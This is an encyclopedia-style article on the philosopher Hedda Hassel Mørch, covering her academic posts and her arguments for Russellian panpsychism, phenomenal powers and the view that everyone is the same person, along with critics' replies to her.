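# Hedda Hassel Mørch: career and philosophical work

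## Education, posts and collaborators

Hedda Hassel Mørch (the surname sounds like "murk") is a Norwegian philosopher who works on the mind and metaphysics, and a professor at the University of Inland Norway in Lillehammer. She studies the mind–body problem, or how consciousness fits into the physical world. She defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, which is an old idea that has gained new supporters in recent decades. She also argues that conscious states are causal powers, and has examined integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's account of which physical systems are conscious.

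Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with feeling pain or seeing red. In *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023), Mørch separates this from functional consciousness, meaning abilities such as reasoning or processing information, which give much less reason to doubt that reality is purely physical. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the problem of explaining why phenomenal consciousness accompanies physical processes at all. His "easy" problems concern behaviour and cognitive function, such as how a creature tells stimuli apart or reports on its own states.

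Physicalism, the majority position among philosophers today, is the view that consciousness is wholly physical, perhaps a type of brain activity or a kind of information processing in the brain. Dualism is the view that consciousness and the physical are distinct and equally fundamental. Panpsychism is the view that every fundamental or properly unified concrete thing has some form of consciousness, however simple.

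Mørch explains in her doctoral thesis, *Panpsychism and Causation* (2014), that panpsychism does not apply to numbers and other abstract objects, and does not require that tables, chairs or rocks be conscious. A rock is presumably neither fundamental nor unified in the right way, so it has mentality only through its parts, much as a society has mentality only through its people. She leaves open which things besides particles and animals are properly unified, with cells and molecules as candidates.

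Mørch told the science writer John Horgan, in *Beyond Physicalism*, an interview for Scientific American's former blog network, that if she had not studied philosophy she would always have been curious about what philosophers know. If they turned out to know nothing, she would at least not be missing anything. Philosophy of mind attracted her because philosophers there clearly had useful work to do. In ethics, one might decide that there are no moral facts and that only the meanings of "right" and "wrong" remain to be worked out. In metaphysics, a question such as whether the universe is infinite arguably now belongs to science. By contrast, she thought consciousness was obviously real, so the question of how it arises from the brain was not just about words, and science as we know it did not seem able to answer it because it can tackle only the easy problems.

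Physicalists would dispute the last step. In her 2023 book, Mørch reports one of their main reasons: scientists have explained many mysterious phenomena in physical terms, including life, and consciousness may be next. Her reason for choosing the field therefore already includes the philosophical view that the hard problem differs in kind from the problems science has solved before.

When Mørch was about twelve, sitting on a bus, she was suddenly puzzled that she was herself and not someone else. She is not sure what effect this had, but she told Horgan that it may have inclined her towards deflationary views of the self, on which there is no self over and above a person's experiences. She mentioned Derek Parfit, Galen Strawson and Buddhism as examples. She takes a view of this kind in her thesis, where she identifies the subject with its experiences.

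### Training at Oslo

Mørch took her B.A., M.A. and Ph.D. at the University of Oslo, with Camilla Serck-Hanssen as her supervisor. The abstract of another thesis, which gives no degree or date but may well be from her M.A., already contains much of her later programme. In it she argues that ordinary physicalism conflicts with realism about consciousness, with realism about force and causality, and with the idea that things must have intrinsic properties, meaning properties that don't consist in relations to other things. She proposes that panpsychism can accommodate all three. If this is the M.A. thesis, she had linked panpsychism to causation before she began her doctorate.

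Oslo's Faculty of Humanities funded Mørch's doctoral work. She signed the acknowledgements in December 2013, and the thesis is dated January 2014. In it she gives a new argument for panpsychism based on the experience of causation, and treats the merging of simple minds into complex ones as a causal process. Toni Kannisto, Jonas Jervell Indregard and Jacob Lautrup Kristensen, colleagues she calls "the three Kantians", commented on the whole first draft.

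Mørch looked largely abroad for specialists in panpsychism. Chalmers became her second, external supervisor and commented on the thesis and on many talks based on it. He hosted her for a long visit to the Australian National University in Canberra, where he ran a reading group on panpsychism, and for a shorter one to New York University. She lists Chalmers with Strawson and Thomas Nagel among recent defenders of panpsychism, but adds in a footnote that defending the view does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

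In 2012 Chalmers invited her to a workshop at the Great Barrier Reef on panpsychism and the combination problem, the question of how simple consciousness in particles could yield the complex consciousness of humans and animals. Many philosophers regard this as the most serious difficulty for panpsychism. The material she presented became the fifth and sixth chapters of her thesis, and she thanks the participants for their suggestions.

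Philip Goff, a British philosopher who also writes on panpsychism, invited Mørch to ANU. He gave her extensive comments on the thesis and on earlier talks and drafts, and she thanks him for discussions from which she "learned and benefitted immensely". They had already published together by then. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, credits both with a 2012 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gerald Vision's *Re-Emergence*, a book about the place of conscious properties in a material world.

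Sam Coleman, another philosopher of mind, commented on her work and gave her a chance to speak at a conference on phenomenal qualities, the felt qualities of experience. She found this a great help in working out the ideas in her thesis. Coleman later edited *The Knowledge Argument* (2019), a collection on a well-known argument against physicalism, and PhilPeople lists a chapter by Mørch in it.

While still a doctoral student, Mørch organised a workshop called "Panpsychism, Russellian Monism and the Nature of the Physical". According to PhilPeople, it took place in Oslo on 23 and 24 August 2013. Chalmers took part, and Mørch presented some of her thesis, which she finished a few months later. Russellian monism is a family of views that go back to Bertrand Russell. They start from the idea that physics describes only the structure of matter, which leaves room for an inner nature that has this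 structure. Mørch favours Russellian panpsychism, the version on which that inner nature is consciousness.

### Oslo and New York

After her doctorate, Mørch held a postdoctoral position that linked Oslo with NYU's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness. Its dates are only partly known. Horgan first heard her speak in 2015, at an NYU workshop on IIT, and met her again at later events there, but the talk doesn't prove that she already had a post at the university. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, her 2016 paper for the online conference Minds Online, is firmer evidence because it gives her affiliation as "NYU / University of Oslo". In September 2018, the hosts of the philosophy podcast The Panpsycast (2018) introduced her as a postdoc at Oslo who had previously been at the NYU center.

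The New York affiliation therefore covered at least part of 2016 and had ended by September 2018, while the Oslo affiliation lasted at least until then. This fits an October 2018 entry in Oslo's repository, which lists Mørch's paper *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?* (2018) under the university's philosophy department. None of these sources gives her exact start or end dates, or names a funder for the postdoctoral years. The faculty funding she acknowledges in her thesis was for the doctorate.

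She seems to have started working on Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) in this period. The thesis's detailed table of contents has no heading for it, but by 2016 she was asking whether IIT and Russellian panpsychism could both be true, and she published the resulting article in *Erkenntnis* in 2019. She also continued to work on causation. PhilPeople lists a 2017 article in *Philosophical Perspectives* on evolution and the causal powers of experience, and a 2019 chapter on the experience of causation in *The Routledge Handbook of Panpsychism*, edited by William Seager. Much of the research that her later career builds on thus dates from a few years around the postdoc.

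Mørch's curriculum vitae links to the website of YHouse, a New York organisation, so she had some connection with it. It is unclear what she did there or when, and the link alone is not enough evidence that she held a post or received a grant.

### Inland Norway

No available source gives the date on which Mørch took up her post in Lillehammer. The earliest dated record is for a departmental research seminar on 11 March 2021, where Durham University's *Does panpsychism mean that "we are all one"?* lists her at Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences. Together with the September 2018 podcast, this places the move within a period of two and a half years. An older version of her PhilPeople profile lists her as an associate professor in the Department of Law, Philosophy and International Studies.

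She kept a link with her old university through ConsciousBrainConcepts, an interdisciplinary project at Oslo led by the philosopher Sebastian Watzl. The other principal investigators are Johan Frederik Storm, a physiologist in the medical faculty, the psychologist Rene Huster and the philosopher Solveig Aasen. Their premise, as the University of Oslo describes it, is that unclear concepts hold back the science of consciousness. They want to apply conceptual engineering, in which philosophers propose improved concepts instead of only analysing existing ones, and use the results in designing experiments. They hope to test whether perception requires consciousness and whether consciousness requires attention, among other questions. They also aim to compare the main theories of consciousness experimentally, and to set up a master's programme and a research centre in Oslo.

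Mørch and Herman Cappelen of the University of Hong Kong are the consortium's two external members. The University of Oslo does not specify what she contributes. Its list of the project's recent articles, which runs to 2022, includes philosophical papers by Watzl and by Andrew Lee and many neuroscience papers from Storm's group on anaesthesia, sleep and dreaming, but nothing by Mørch. Her membership shows that consciousness researchers in Oslo wanted her in the discussion, but it is hardly evidence that she runs experiments or that the project's scientists share her panpsychism.

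Older and newer descriptions of Mørch's post differ partly because her employer has since changed its name, though she did not change employers. According to Sikt's *University of Inland Norway*, an entry in a Norwegian database of public administration, a merger created Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences on 1 January 2017. The King in Council, which formally establishes universities in Norway, granted it university status on 8 November 2024. Sikt gives the same date for its change of name to the University of Inland Norway but marks that date as unconfirmed, and the institution planned to introduce the new name and logo from 28 November.

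She has since been promoted to professor at the University of Inland Norway, in the same Lillehammer department as before, according to her latest PhilPeople profile, which is undated but lists an article from 2026. The date of the promotion is unknown, but two documents suggest 2025 or the very start of 2026. The magazine's author page, Nautilus' *Hedda Hassel Mørch*, still gives her rank as associate professor and lists an essay of hers from 24 February 2025. In January 2026 the Bochum philosopher Tobias Schlicht (2026) called her "Prof." in *Workshop on Panpsychism with Prof. Hedda Hassel Mørch, Bochum*. But editors do not always keep author notes up to date, and academics use "Prof." loosely, so the year remains a guess.

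Schlicht's workshop, at Ruhr University Bochum on 29 and 30 January 2026, took its themes from Mørch's 2023 book. The programme included Tim Crane of Vienna on "Mørch's Argument for Panpsychism", Brad Saad of Oxford on emergent panpsychism and a form of dualism, and Luke Roelofs, whom Mørch had thanked in her thesis twelve years earlier as one of the young researchers she had discussed panpsychism with. Mørch gave the opening talk, planned as a case for panpsychism from the problem of consciousness, and the closing talk, planned as a case from the problem of causation, with its possible consequences for the combination problem.

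## The case for panpsychism in her book and public writing

Mørch made her case for panpsychism to general readers in *Is Matter Conscious?* (2017), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. She discusses the hard problem of consciousness alongside a less familiar puzzle about matter, and argues that one idea may solve both.

### From physics to experience

Mørch's argument starts from the claim that physicists can tell us what particles do and how they relate to other things, but not what particles are like in themselves. To have a charge is to repel particles with the same charge and attract those with the opposite one. To have mass is to respond to forces and to attract other masses. Physicists can also describe mass as curving space-time or interacting with the Higgs field, but these are still relations. She traces this limit to mathematics, the language of physics, which can express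 only structure. All we know about a number, for instance, is how it relates to other mathematical objects.

Mørch thinks better physics would not help. Questions about how matter can be both wave-like and particle-like, or what happens when a quantum wavefunction collapses, are about which structure the world has. Newton's physics is easy to picture but leaves the same gap. Calling its particles solid does not fill it, because solidity is just the tendency to resist overlap with other particles.

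Mørch next argues that structure must belong to something. A relation needs things to relate, and if the universe were only structure, nothing would clearly distinguish it from a mathematical abstraction. She compares what physicists describe to software, which needs hardware to run on. Strawson calls the question of what this hardware is "the hard problem of matter". Some philosophers reject the question because they think only relations exist. Mørch first replies that this view strongly conflicts with intuition, which will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. Her contrast between a concrete universe and an abstract one is a stronger argument, though an opponent could still treat concreteness as a basic fact with nothing further underlying it.

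Consciousness is the one thing we know that might fill the gap. Mørch imagines someone who has never seen or heard of red and one day hallucinates a big red patch. This person learns what red is like without knowing that it resembles orange, that tomatoes are red, or which wavelengths of light go with it. She concludes that we know something about experiences as they are in themselves, and that there is more to them than structure, though they may have structure too.

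Finally, she extends the idea from brains to matter in general. If our rich experiences have the structure scientists find in our brains, much simpler experiences may have the structure scientists find in particles. An electron would be a stream of tiny experiences, and attracting and repelling would be what that stream does. She generalises because brains consist of ordinary matter, and it would be odd if they alone had this kind of inner nature.

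This last step makes panpsychism a reasonable hypothesis if one accepts the earlier steps, but it does not prove it, because matter could have some other inner nature. Mørch considers the proposal that this nature is "protoconscious" or neutral, meaning neither conscious nor known to science. She objects that such properties are themselves mysterious, so their defenders add one mystery to another and hope that the two cancel out. This is a fair complaint about how little the proposal explains, but a weaker reason to think it false, since humans may not be acquainted with the inner nature of most things.

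Mørch credits Leibniz with seeing the connection in the late seventeenth century and Russell with its precise modern form. In the essay she calls Russellian monism "dual-aspect monism" and treats Russellian panpsychism as its most radical version.

### Physicalism, dualism and the combination problem

In her interview with Horgan, Mørch argued that panpsychism's two main rivals fail to account for consciousness: physicalism implies that it doesn't exist, and dualism implies that it doesn't matter. She argued that physical science cannot capture what it is like to see red or be in pain. If consciousness is wholly physical, it therefore has no qualitative or subjective side and is not really consciousness. Her objection to dualism was that scientists have found no sign of non-physical forces acting on the brain. If consciousness is separate from the physical world, it probably does not influence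 what we do, a view called epiphenomenalism.

Panpsychism is supposed to escape both charges. On this view, consciousness is real, and a purely physical description leaves it out because such a description covers only structure. Consciousness is what has the structure that scientists describe, so when a brain acts, experiences are acting, and there is no additional force that scientists should have detected.

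Few physicalists would accept the first charge. Surveys suggest that slightly more than half of academic philosophers accept physicalism and about a third reject it, according to Scientific American. Most of these physicalists think that consciousness exists and is physical. They would say that a physical description can be about an experience without conveying how it feels. Mørch is more careful in the Nautilus essay, where she writes only that physicalism "arguably" makes the subjective side of consciousness an illusion.

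Panpsychism's answer to epiphenomenalism is also incomplete. If some other inner nature could have had exactly the same structure as pain, the body would have moved in the same way, and it is hard to see what difference the painfulness made. Mørch needs the further claim that experiences have their effects because of how they feel, which she defends elsewhere as the phenomenal powers view.

The main difficulty for her view is the combination problem, which asks how simple experiences in particles could add up to one unified mind. A hundred people who each feel a slight itch do not produce a single person with a terrible one, and it is not obvious why particles would be different. Mørch admits that this problem looks "suspiciously similar" to the hard problem that panpsychism was supposed to solve.

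Mørch gives two reasons for thinking the combination problem is less hard than the problem of getting consciousness from matter that has none. Getting one form of consciousness from another seems easier, and philosophers have spent far less time on the combination problem, so there is more hope of an undiscovered solution. She adds that many people find this unconvincing. The second reason supports continuing to work on panpsychism more than it supports believing it. The first has some force, but only if the step from many minds to one is smaller than it looks. The essay does not explain how that step happens, though Mørch had proposed an explanation in her thesis.

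### Replies to Horgan and Coyne

Horgan had called integrated information theory an example of "neo-geocentrism", in which people project human traits onto nature. Mørch answered that what one person sees as anthropocentrism another may see as anti-exceptionalism. If everything is conscious, consciousness is not a rare property that only humans and animals have, which makes panpsychism more like the move to a sun-centred astronomy than a retreat from it. She also stressed that panpsychists project only extremely simple qualities, not human-like thought or self-awareness. In the Nautilus essay she adds that an inner nature is needed to distinguish a real structure from an abstract one, so the argument for it does not start from consciousness.

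Horgan conceded that he may have been too critical. Mørch's reply answers the accusation of vanity, since panpsychists aren't claiming that the universe resembles us in any flattering way. But a property can be rare without making its owners a miraculous exception. Few things digest food, for example, and that is no reason to think that electrons digest to some small degree. The appeal to anti-exceptionalism helps panpsychism only if consciousness, unlike digestion, cannot come from parts that lack it. To show that, Mørch has to return to the hard problem, so the reply gives her no new argument for panpsychism.

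The biologist Jerry Coyne was much more hostile. After he criticised an hour-long BBC programme in which Mørch, Goff and Eccy de Jonge defended panpsychism, Mørch left a courteous comment on his website. She accepted that the view might not sound plausible from a short presentation and linked to her Nautilus essay. She said the combination problem was probably the most serious problem for panpsychism, but not a knock-down objection, because she, Goff and others had argued that it is easier than the original hard problem and had suggested solutions.

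Coyne replied to the essay in *Another panpsychist flogs a dead theory* (2020). He complained that there is no evidence for panpsychism, and that its defenders resemble theologians who put God into the gaps in scientific knowledge. He called the question of what matter is in itself meaningless, because a complete description of particles and their interactions leaves nothing to ask. He also noted that the essay has no solution to the combination problem.

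Coyne relied on the philosopher Patricia Churchland for his case against the hard problem. She points out that scientists have solved problems that once seemed intractable after the right tools arrived. She also argues that it is unfair to fault a theory of smell for not making people who learn it smell mint, just as a student who fully understands pregnancy does not become pregnant.

This comparison counts against anyone who thinks a theory is incomplete because it doesn't supply the experience itself. It has less bearing on Mørch's main question, why brain processes come with any experience at all. A student of biology can work out why fertilisation leads to pregnancy, but Mørch claims that no amount of physical detail would let us work out why brain processes lead to pain. Churchland's historical point is harder to answer. Mørch replies in effect that other puzzles were different because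 we could always see that more physical detail would settle them, as the discovery of DNA's structure did for heredity. But this may be easier to see in hindsight.

Coyne sometimes read Mørch carelessly. He described the combination problem as one about particles with "no subjective consciousness", which is the opposite of her view, and took her to be claiming that electrons think. He also passed over her argument that a concrete universe must differ from an abstract structure. Her comment corrected the impression that panpsychists ignore their hardest problem, but the essay she linked to offered no solution, so it did not answer Coyne's complaint on that point.

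She did not answer the demand for evidence there either. She holds that experiments reveal only more structure, so she could not have answered it with one. The lack of an experiment doesn't in itself favour physicalism, because physicalists, dualists and panpsychists can all accept the same correlations between brain states and experiences. One has to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity and explanatory power, and someone who distrusts those grounds may prefer not to choose.

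### The 2023 book and two rival theories

*Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* is a short introduction of 67 pages, excluding references. Mørch covers consciousness and physicalism in 22 pages, dualism in 15, subjective idealism and phenomenalism in seven, and dual-aspect monism, which she divides into panpsychism and panprotopsychism, in 19. The brief conclusion mentions mysterianism, the view that humans may be unable to solve the problem of consciousness.

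In her other writing, Mørch treats the threat of epiphenomenalism as the main problem for dualism. She thinks the main problem for subjective idealism is that it loses the physical world, which becomes merely an illusion, as she puts it in an abstract on PhilPeople. Panpsychists can keep the physical world. In the Nautilus essay, she insists that matter exists entirely independently of human consciousness, though not of consciousness altogether, because matter has its own.

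Phenomenalism is a closer competitor. Michael Pelczar, its leading current defender, holds in *Defending Phenomenalism* (2019) that physical things are a certain kind of possibility for experience. On this view, roughly, to say that there is a tree in an empty garden is to say that certain experiences of a tree are possible there. A Russellian panpsychist thinks the garden contains something actual, namely matter with an inner nature of its own. In a 2023 book, Pelczar argued that phenomenalism is better than materialism, dualism and Russellian panpsychism, mainly because it is simpler.

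Mørch took up that challenge in *Is Phenomenalism Superior to Russellian Panpsychism as a Theory of Consciousness and Matter?* (2025). Pelczar's theory is more economical in one respect, since he doesn't need countless streams of experience in particles or an account of how they combine. But simplicity counts in a theory's favour only if the theory explains as much as its rivals. The premise of Mørch's 2017 essay, that structure must belong to something, suggests the worry that phenomenalists can't explain why possibilities for experience follow strict and stable patterns, since they posit nothing behind those possibilities. Pelczar could answer that the panpsychist's explanation also has to stop somewhere.

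The other comparison is with a new form of panpsychism. In "Superpsychism", Susan Schneider and Mark Bailey propose that space-time and ordinary human consciousness both emerge from a deeper level of reality that is not in space or time. They call this level prototime and describe it as a network of perfectly coherent quantum entanglement relations. Quantum systems are entangled when they can't be fully described separately. In Schneider and Bailey's view, the network also has a fundamental form of consciousness, called superconsciousness. According to Closer To Truth's *Schneider and Bailey's Entangled Superpsychism*, they believe their interpretation of quantum mechanics best explains superposition, the double-slit experiment and other puzzling results.

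Mørch's comment on their article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2026. She writes as "we" in the abstract, which suggests a co-author, but she doesn't name one there. The title asks whether the emergence of space-time and of consciousness could be the same, and the first objection concerns whether superpsychism succeeds in explaining or reducing space-time.

Mørch had already told Horgan that she doubted quantum theory has a special connection with consciousness, because any physical structure, quantum or classical, needs an inner nature. She also doubted that entanglement helps with the combination problem. An entangled system, like a unified mind, is more than the sum of its parts, but the evidence suggests that the whole universe is entangled, while our consciousness stays within the brain. Schneider and Bailey start from a consciousness that underlies everything,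 so they face the related question of how it gives rise to many separate minds.

### One self or many

That question also arises in Mørch's recent work on personal identity. Her childhood puzzlement on the bus may have inclined her towards a deflationary view of the self, but she has since explored universalism about personal identity, the view that there is only one person, who has every experience.

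In *Does Panpsychism Mean That "We Are All One"?* (2024), Mørch asks whether panpsychism makes egoism irrational as well as immoral. Her answer, as Roelofs and Kuske (2024) describe it in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, depends on what "all one" means.

| Sense in which we are "all one" | Does panpsychism support it? | Would it make egoism irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| We are parts of one whole | Yes, if the cosmos is the fundamental conscious thing | No |
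| We share one nature | Yes | No |
| We share a deeper "transcendental" self but have separate everyday selves | Unclear, since the idea may be incoherent | Unclear |
| We are the very same person | To a moderate degree | Yes |

Sharing a whole or a nature with others does not make their pain mine, so it gives an egoist no reason to care about it. Only the claim that we are one person gives such a reason, and Mørch reaches that claim through Derek Parfit's puzzles about identity. Human beings, as scientists describe them, are not fundamental things, and whether a given human has survived some change may be settled only by convention, or not at all. Yet it seems absurd that my own existence could be a matter of convention.

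Mørch sees three possible solutions. The first is to accept that there is no self of the kind we seem to have, which fits physicalism. The second is to posit an individual self that is more fundamental than the human body, which fits substance dualism. The third is to identify the self with something universal. Panpsychists can propose fundamental consciousness as this universal self, but they have no good candidate for an individual self more fundamental than the body.

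Roelofs and Kuske think this shifts the balance somewhat towards the shared self. In a companion article, Kuske and Roelofs (2024) point out that this view, universalism, doesn't follow directly from panpsychism. It fits badly with some versions, on which individual minds are new things that emerge from simpler consciousness, because there would then really be many minds. Mørch's account of how simple minds merge into complex ones looks closer to these versions, so she may have less support for universalism than other panpsychists do.

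She makes a separate case, which does not depend on panpsychism, in *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025), also for Nautilus. She begins with the difficulty of saying what keeps an individual the same over time. Hume looked inward and found only passing experiences, not a soul, and the matter in our bodies changes. Memory and personality seem more promising, but Mørch adapts an example from Roderick Chisholm in which you are about to take a pill that will erase both and then undergo surgery without anaesthetic. Most people would still fear the pain as their own. And if a person split in two like an amoeba, it would be arbitrary to call only one half the original, and odd to say that the person had died, since either half alone would have counted as survival. The remaining possibility is that both halves are the same person, in two places.

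The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had drawn the same conclusion from another case. In *One Self* (1990), he imagines you and a duplicate lying unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you to the other place, yet at the end the two of you seem to have swapped. He says you will wake up in both places.

An obvious objection is that I am not aware of your experiences. Mørch replies that I am not aware of last night's forgotten dreams either, and they were still mine. If one person can have experiences at different times that are cut off from each other, perhaps one person can also have them in different places.

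Her positive argument, which she takes from Zuboff, is that an experience is mine because it is immediately present, and every experience is immediately present. To the objection that your experiences are present to you and mine to me, she replies that when she looks for this "you", she finds only a featureless point of view, exactly like any other. The argument is weakest where it moves from points of view that are exactly alike to one point of view that everybody shares, since two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Mørch notes that we already treat our past and present points of view as the same one. A Buddhist or a follower of Parfit could reply that this is the mistake, and that there is no lasting self in either case.

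Whether no self lasts or everyone shares one self matters for egoism. If no self lasts, people have no future selves to be selfish for, although they might respond by caring about nobody's future, including their own. If everyone shares one self, every conscious being's experiences are also one's own, and it is rational to care about them as such. That self would live for as long as anything is conscious, but it would undergo every horror that anyone undergoes, and no other self would exist. Mørch does not count such consequences as evidence for or against the view.

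If panpsychism is true, a shared self would extend well beyond people and animals. Roelofs and Kuske observe that a person would share it with the mosquito they squashed and the sewage in the drain. It is less clear how a person should act on this, since two electrons moving apart might be escaping pain or seeking pleasure, and nothing in their behaviour favours either explanation.

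## Consciousness and causation, from the thesis to the later papers

In her thesis, Mørch considers whether dispositions, rather than consciousness, could be what has the structure physicists describe. Dispositions are tendencies to act in certain ways, such as an electron's tendency to repel other electrons, and many philosophers think that physical things have basic ones. If these dispositions are enough to make the structure real, there is no need to posit categorical properties, meaning what a thing is like apart from its dispositions, and one argument for panpsychism fails. Mørch responds by arguing that the dispositions themselves are mental.

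### The argument from causation

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All physical things have real causal powers, which amount to more than regular patterns of events.
2. The only such powers whose nature we know, or can form a positive idea of, are mental.
3. The powers of physical things have a nature that we can know or form a positive idea of.
4. Therefore, all physical things have mental properties.

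Mørch finds versions of this argument in Leibniz, Schopenhauer and William James. Leibniz wrote that our clearest idea of active power comes from the mind, and Schopenhauer took the will he found in himself to be the inner nature of everything. On her reading, four opponents of panpsychism, Hume, Thomas Reid, Ernst Mach and Bertrand Russell, also accepted some version of the inference but used it to argue that one of the premises must be false.

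One reason to accept the first premise is that, without powers, nothing explains why the world is so regular. Critics answer that powers only add another unexplained fact. Mørch doesn't try to settle this dispute. She relies instead on the premise from her Nautilus essay that structure must belong to something. That something has to be categorical, dispositional or both, and if the only properties we know of either kind are mental, panpsychism follows in every case. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

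### Pain and Hume's challenge

Hume claimed that any cause we experience can be conceived without its effect. We can imagine one billiard ball hitting another and the second staying where it is. He thought the same was true of the will, since a man struck with palsy has to try to move before he finds out that he can't. Mørch agrees that we don't experience a necessary link between trying and succeeding, but she focuses on the earlier link between a motive and the effort it leads to.

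Mørch argues that if someone suddenly feels excruciating pain, has no reason to put up with it, and has some idea of how to make it stop, we can't conceive of them not even trying to. People do put up with pain when they clean a wound or think they deserve punishment, and masochists seek it for the pleasure that comes with it, but in these cases another motive interferes, much as a magnet can keep a dropped piece of metal from falling. She concludes that pain, because of how it feels, necessitates an attempt to avoid it if nothing interferes. The phenomenal powers view is the more general claim that phenomenal properties have their effects in virtue of how they feel.

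Mørch uses "pain" to mean the feeling itself. The claim would be trivial if the word just meant "whatever people try to avoid". In *Phenomenal Powers*, an undated draft that cites work up to 2024, Mørch imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people dislike it. When Maya first feels it, she can tell at once that she and others will try to avoid it. She could tell even if she were so curious about pain that she held on to an electric wire to study it, and so never saw herself pull away. To learn how billiard balls behave, she would have to watch them. The feeling also explains why people regularly avoid pain, so someone who knows how pain feels needs no further law to understand it.

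In the draft, Mørch concedes that we may at first seem able to conceive of pain that has no effects. But she says we can't conceive of pain making people pursue it because of how it feels. She suspects that a perfect reasoner would also find pain without effects inconceivable, but admits that this is hard to show.

How well this answers Hume depends on what he meant. If he thought that we have no concept of causal power, the weaker claim is circular, because it starts by assuming that pain has some power. If he allowed us a bare concept of power but denied that we know of anything that could fit it, pain is a good candidate. Mørch still needs another argument to show that pain is a power and not just something that could be one. She suggests that pain appears to force us to act, and that we should trust this appearance unless we have a reason not to.

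Goff objects that pursuing pain for its own sake may be deeply irrational without being impossible. Mørch replies that we can conceive of pain not being bad, as some theories of value imply, but that this doesn't make it any easier to conceive of pain attracting people because of how it feels. The reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who says they can conceive of pain attracting people in this way, and there is no obvious way to settle that disagreement.

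Extending the argument from pain to electrons takes a further step. A physicalist could propose that physical powers work like pain's power, only without the feeling. Mørch answers that this leaves just "something non-mental that necessitates its effects by its nature", which describes what the power does without giving any idea of what it is. Her answer works only if we accept the third premise, which she defends on the methodological ground that we should not posit properties we can't understand if ones we do understand will serve. This may be good advice for building theories, but it is weak evidence about what electrons are like. She is more cautious in the later draft, where she writes that phenomenal powers suggest panpsychism or a protoconscious version of it, or else that the nature of physical powers is unknown.

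One further gap is that pain and the effort to avoid it belong to one subject, whereas an electron acts on other electrons. In the thesis, Mørch allows that causation between subjects may stay partly mysterious, or that we may be able to work out something about it from our own case. Another gap is that many experiences, such as seeing yellow, don't seem to make us do anything. She is drawn to Charles Hartshorne's view that every experience has some emotional tone, and so at least a weak power that stronger motives usually override.

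### Pain asymbolia and illusions of agency

People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, report that they feel pain but don't mind it, and some laugh at it. If they feel the same pain as everyone else and have no hidden motive for putting up with it, then pain does not necessitate avoidance.

Mørch bases her reply on the philosopher Nikola Grahek's conclusion that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a separate feeling of unpleasantness. Asymbolia patients have only the sensation. Grahek also describes a patient with the opposite condition. When researchers stimulated his skin with a laser, he could not say what kind of sensation it was, only that something between his fingertips and his shoulder was "clearly unpleasant" and that he wanted to avoid it. Mørch therefore assigns the power to the unpleasantness.

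This patient matters to her reply because, without his report, "unpleasantness" could be just a name for whatever makes people avoid pain. His report suggests that unpleasantness is a feeling in its own right. But he is a single case, and his description of a feeling is hard to distinguish from a statement that he wanted the stimulation to stop.

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that a brain signal called the readiness potential comes before people's conscious decisions. Some take this to show that the brain has already decided and that the conscious decision does nothing. Mørch replies that the signal may be an urge to decide, or just an earlier cause of the decision. Her view requires efforts to have causes, so it is compatible with such a signal. Libet did not show that the conscious decision plays no part in causing the action, which he would have had to do to refute her view.

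The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that we infer that we caused an action when a fitting thought comes just before it, rather than experiencing our will at work. In his I Spy experiment, a participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved a computer mouse together over a board of pictures. On some trials the confederate forced the pointer to stop on a picture, such as a swan, and the participant heard the picture's name through headphones. When the name came between one and five seconds before the stop, participants' ratings of how far they had intended the stop reached about 63 on a scale from 1 to 100.

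Mørch can accept many of Wegner's illusions. A gambler who feels that he made the dice land on six is wrong about the result, but he really was hoping and intending. The I Spy experiment is harder for her to explain, because the participants seem to have done nothing, and she holds that we can't be wrong about making an effort while we are making it. She says she has to assume that they misremembered, or that they reported a vaguer sense of responsibility. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since the participants gave their ratings afterwards. But people nearly always report on their efforts afterwards, so her claim is hard to test.

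### Why pain goes with harm

Burning and suffocating harm us and hurt, while eating and resting help us and feel good. James thought this match counts against epiphenomenalism. If pain does nothing, natural selection would not favour creatures that feel it when they burn over creatures that feel it when they breathe.

An epiphenomenalist can reply that pain is a by-product of a brain state that makes creatures avoid harm. Karl Popper's simpler argument, that a useless mind could not have evolved, fails because useless by-products do evolve. But the epiphenomenalist still can't explain why that brain state comes with pain rather than pleasure.

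The evolutionary argument is usually taken to show that feelings must affect behaviour. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), Mørch agrees with the critics William Robinson and Joseph Corabi that this is not enough to explain why harmful things tend to feel painful and beneficial things pleasant. If pain made creatures approach things and pleasure made them avoid things, natural selection would favour creatures that found food painful and fire pleasant, and they could survive as well as we do. So selection produces the match we observe only if pain causes avoidance in particular.

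A dualist who says only that the mind acts on the body has no reason to expect pain to cause avoidance, and has to add a special law linking the two. A physicalist has to add that pain is identical to a brain state that causes avoidance. Mørch thinks these additions need explaining as much as the link between pain and avoidance does. Her own view needs only the general claim that experiences have their effects because of how they feel, so that the feeling of pain determines that it causes avoidance.

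She also considers whether the match could be luck. Some people explain why the laws of physics allow life by saying that there are many universes and we could only find ourselves in one that allows it. This reasoning doesn't explain the match, because creatures with mismatched pleasures and pains would still exist, though they would be more miserable. She sets aside the explanation that God arranged the match, but accepts that theists may read her argument as supporting either God or phenomenal powers.

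In the later draft, Mørch gives a shorter version of the argument, in which she leaves out evolution and asks only why pain leads to avoidance. She notes that this version needs a second principle, that trying to do something tends to result in doing it. Both versions rely on the earlier judgement about what we can conceive. If the feeling of pain doesn't determine what it makes us do, the general claim no longer predicts avoidance. The evolutionary argument shows how much the phenomenal powers view would explain, but it does little to persuade someone who doubts that a feeling can determine its own effects.

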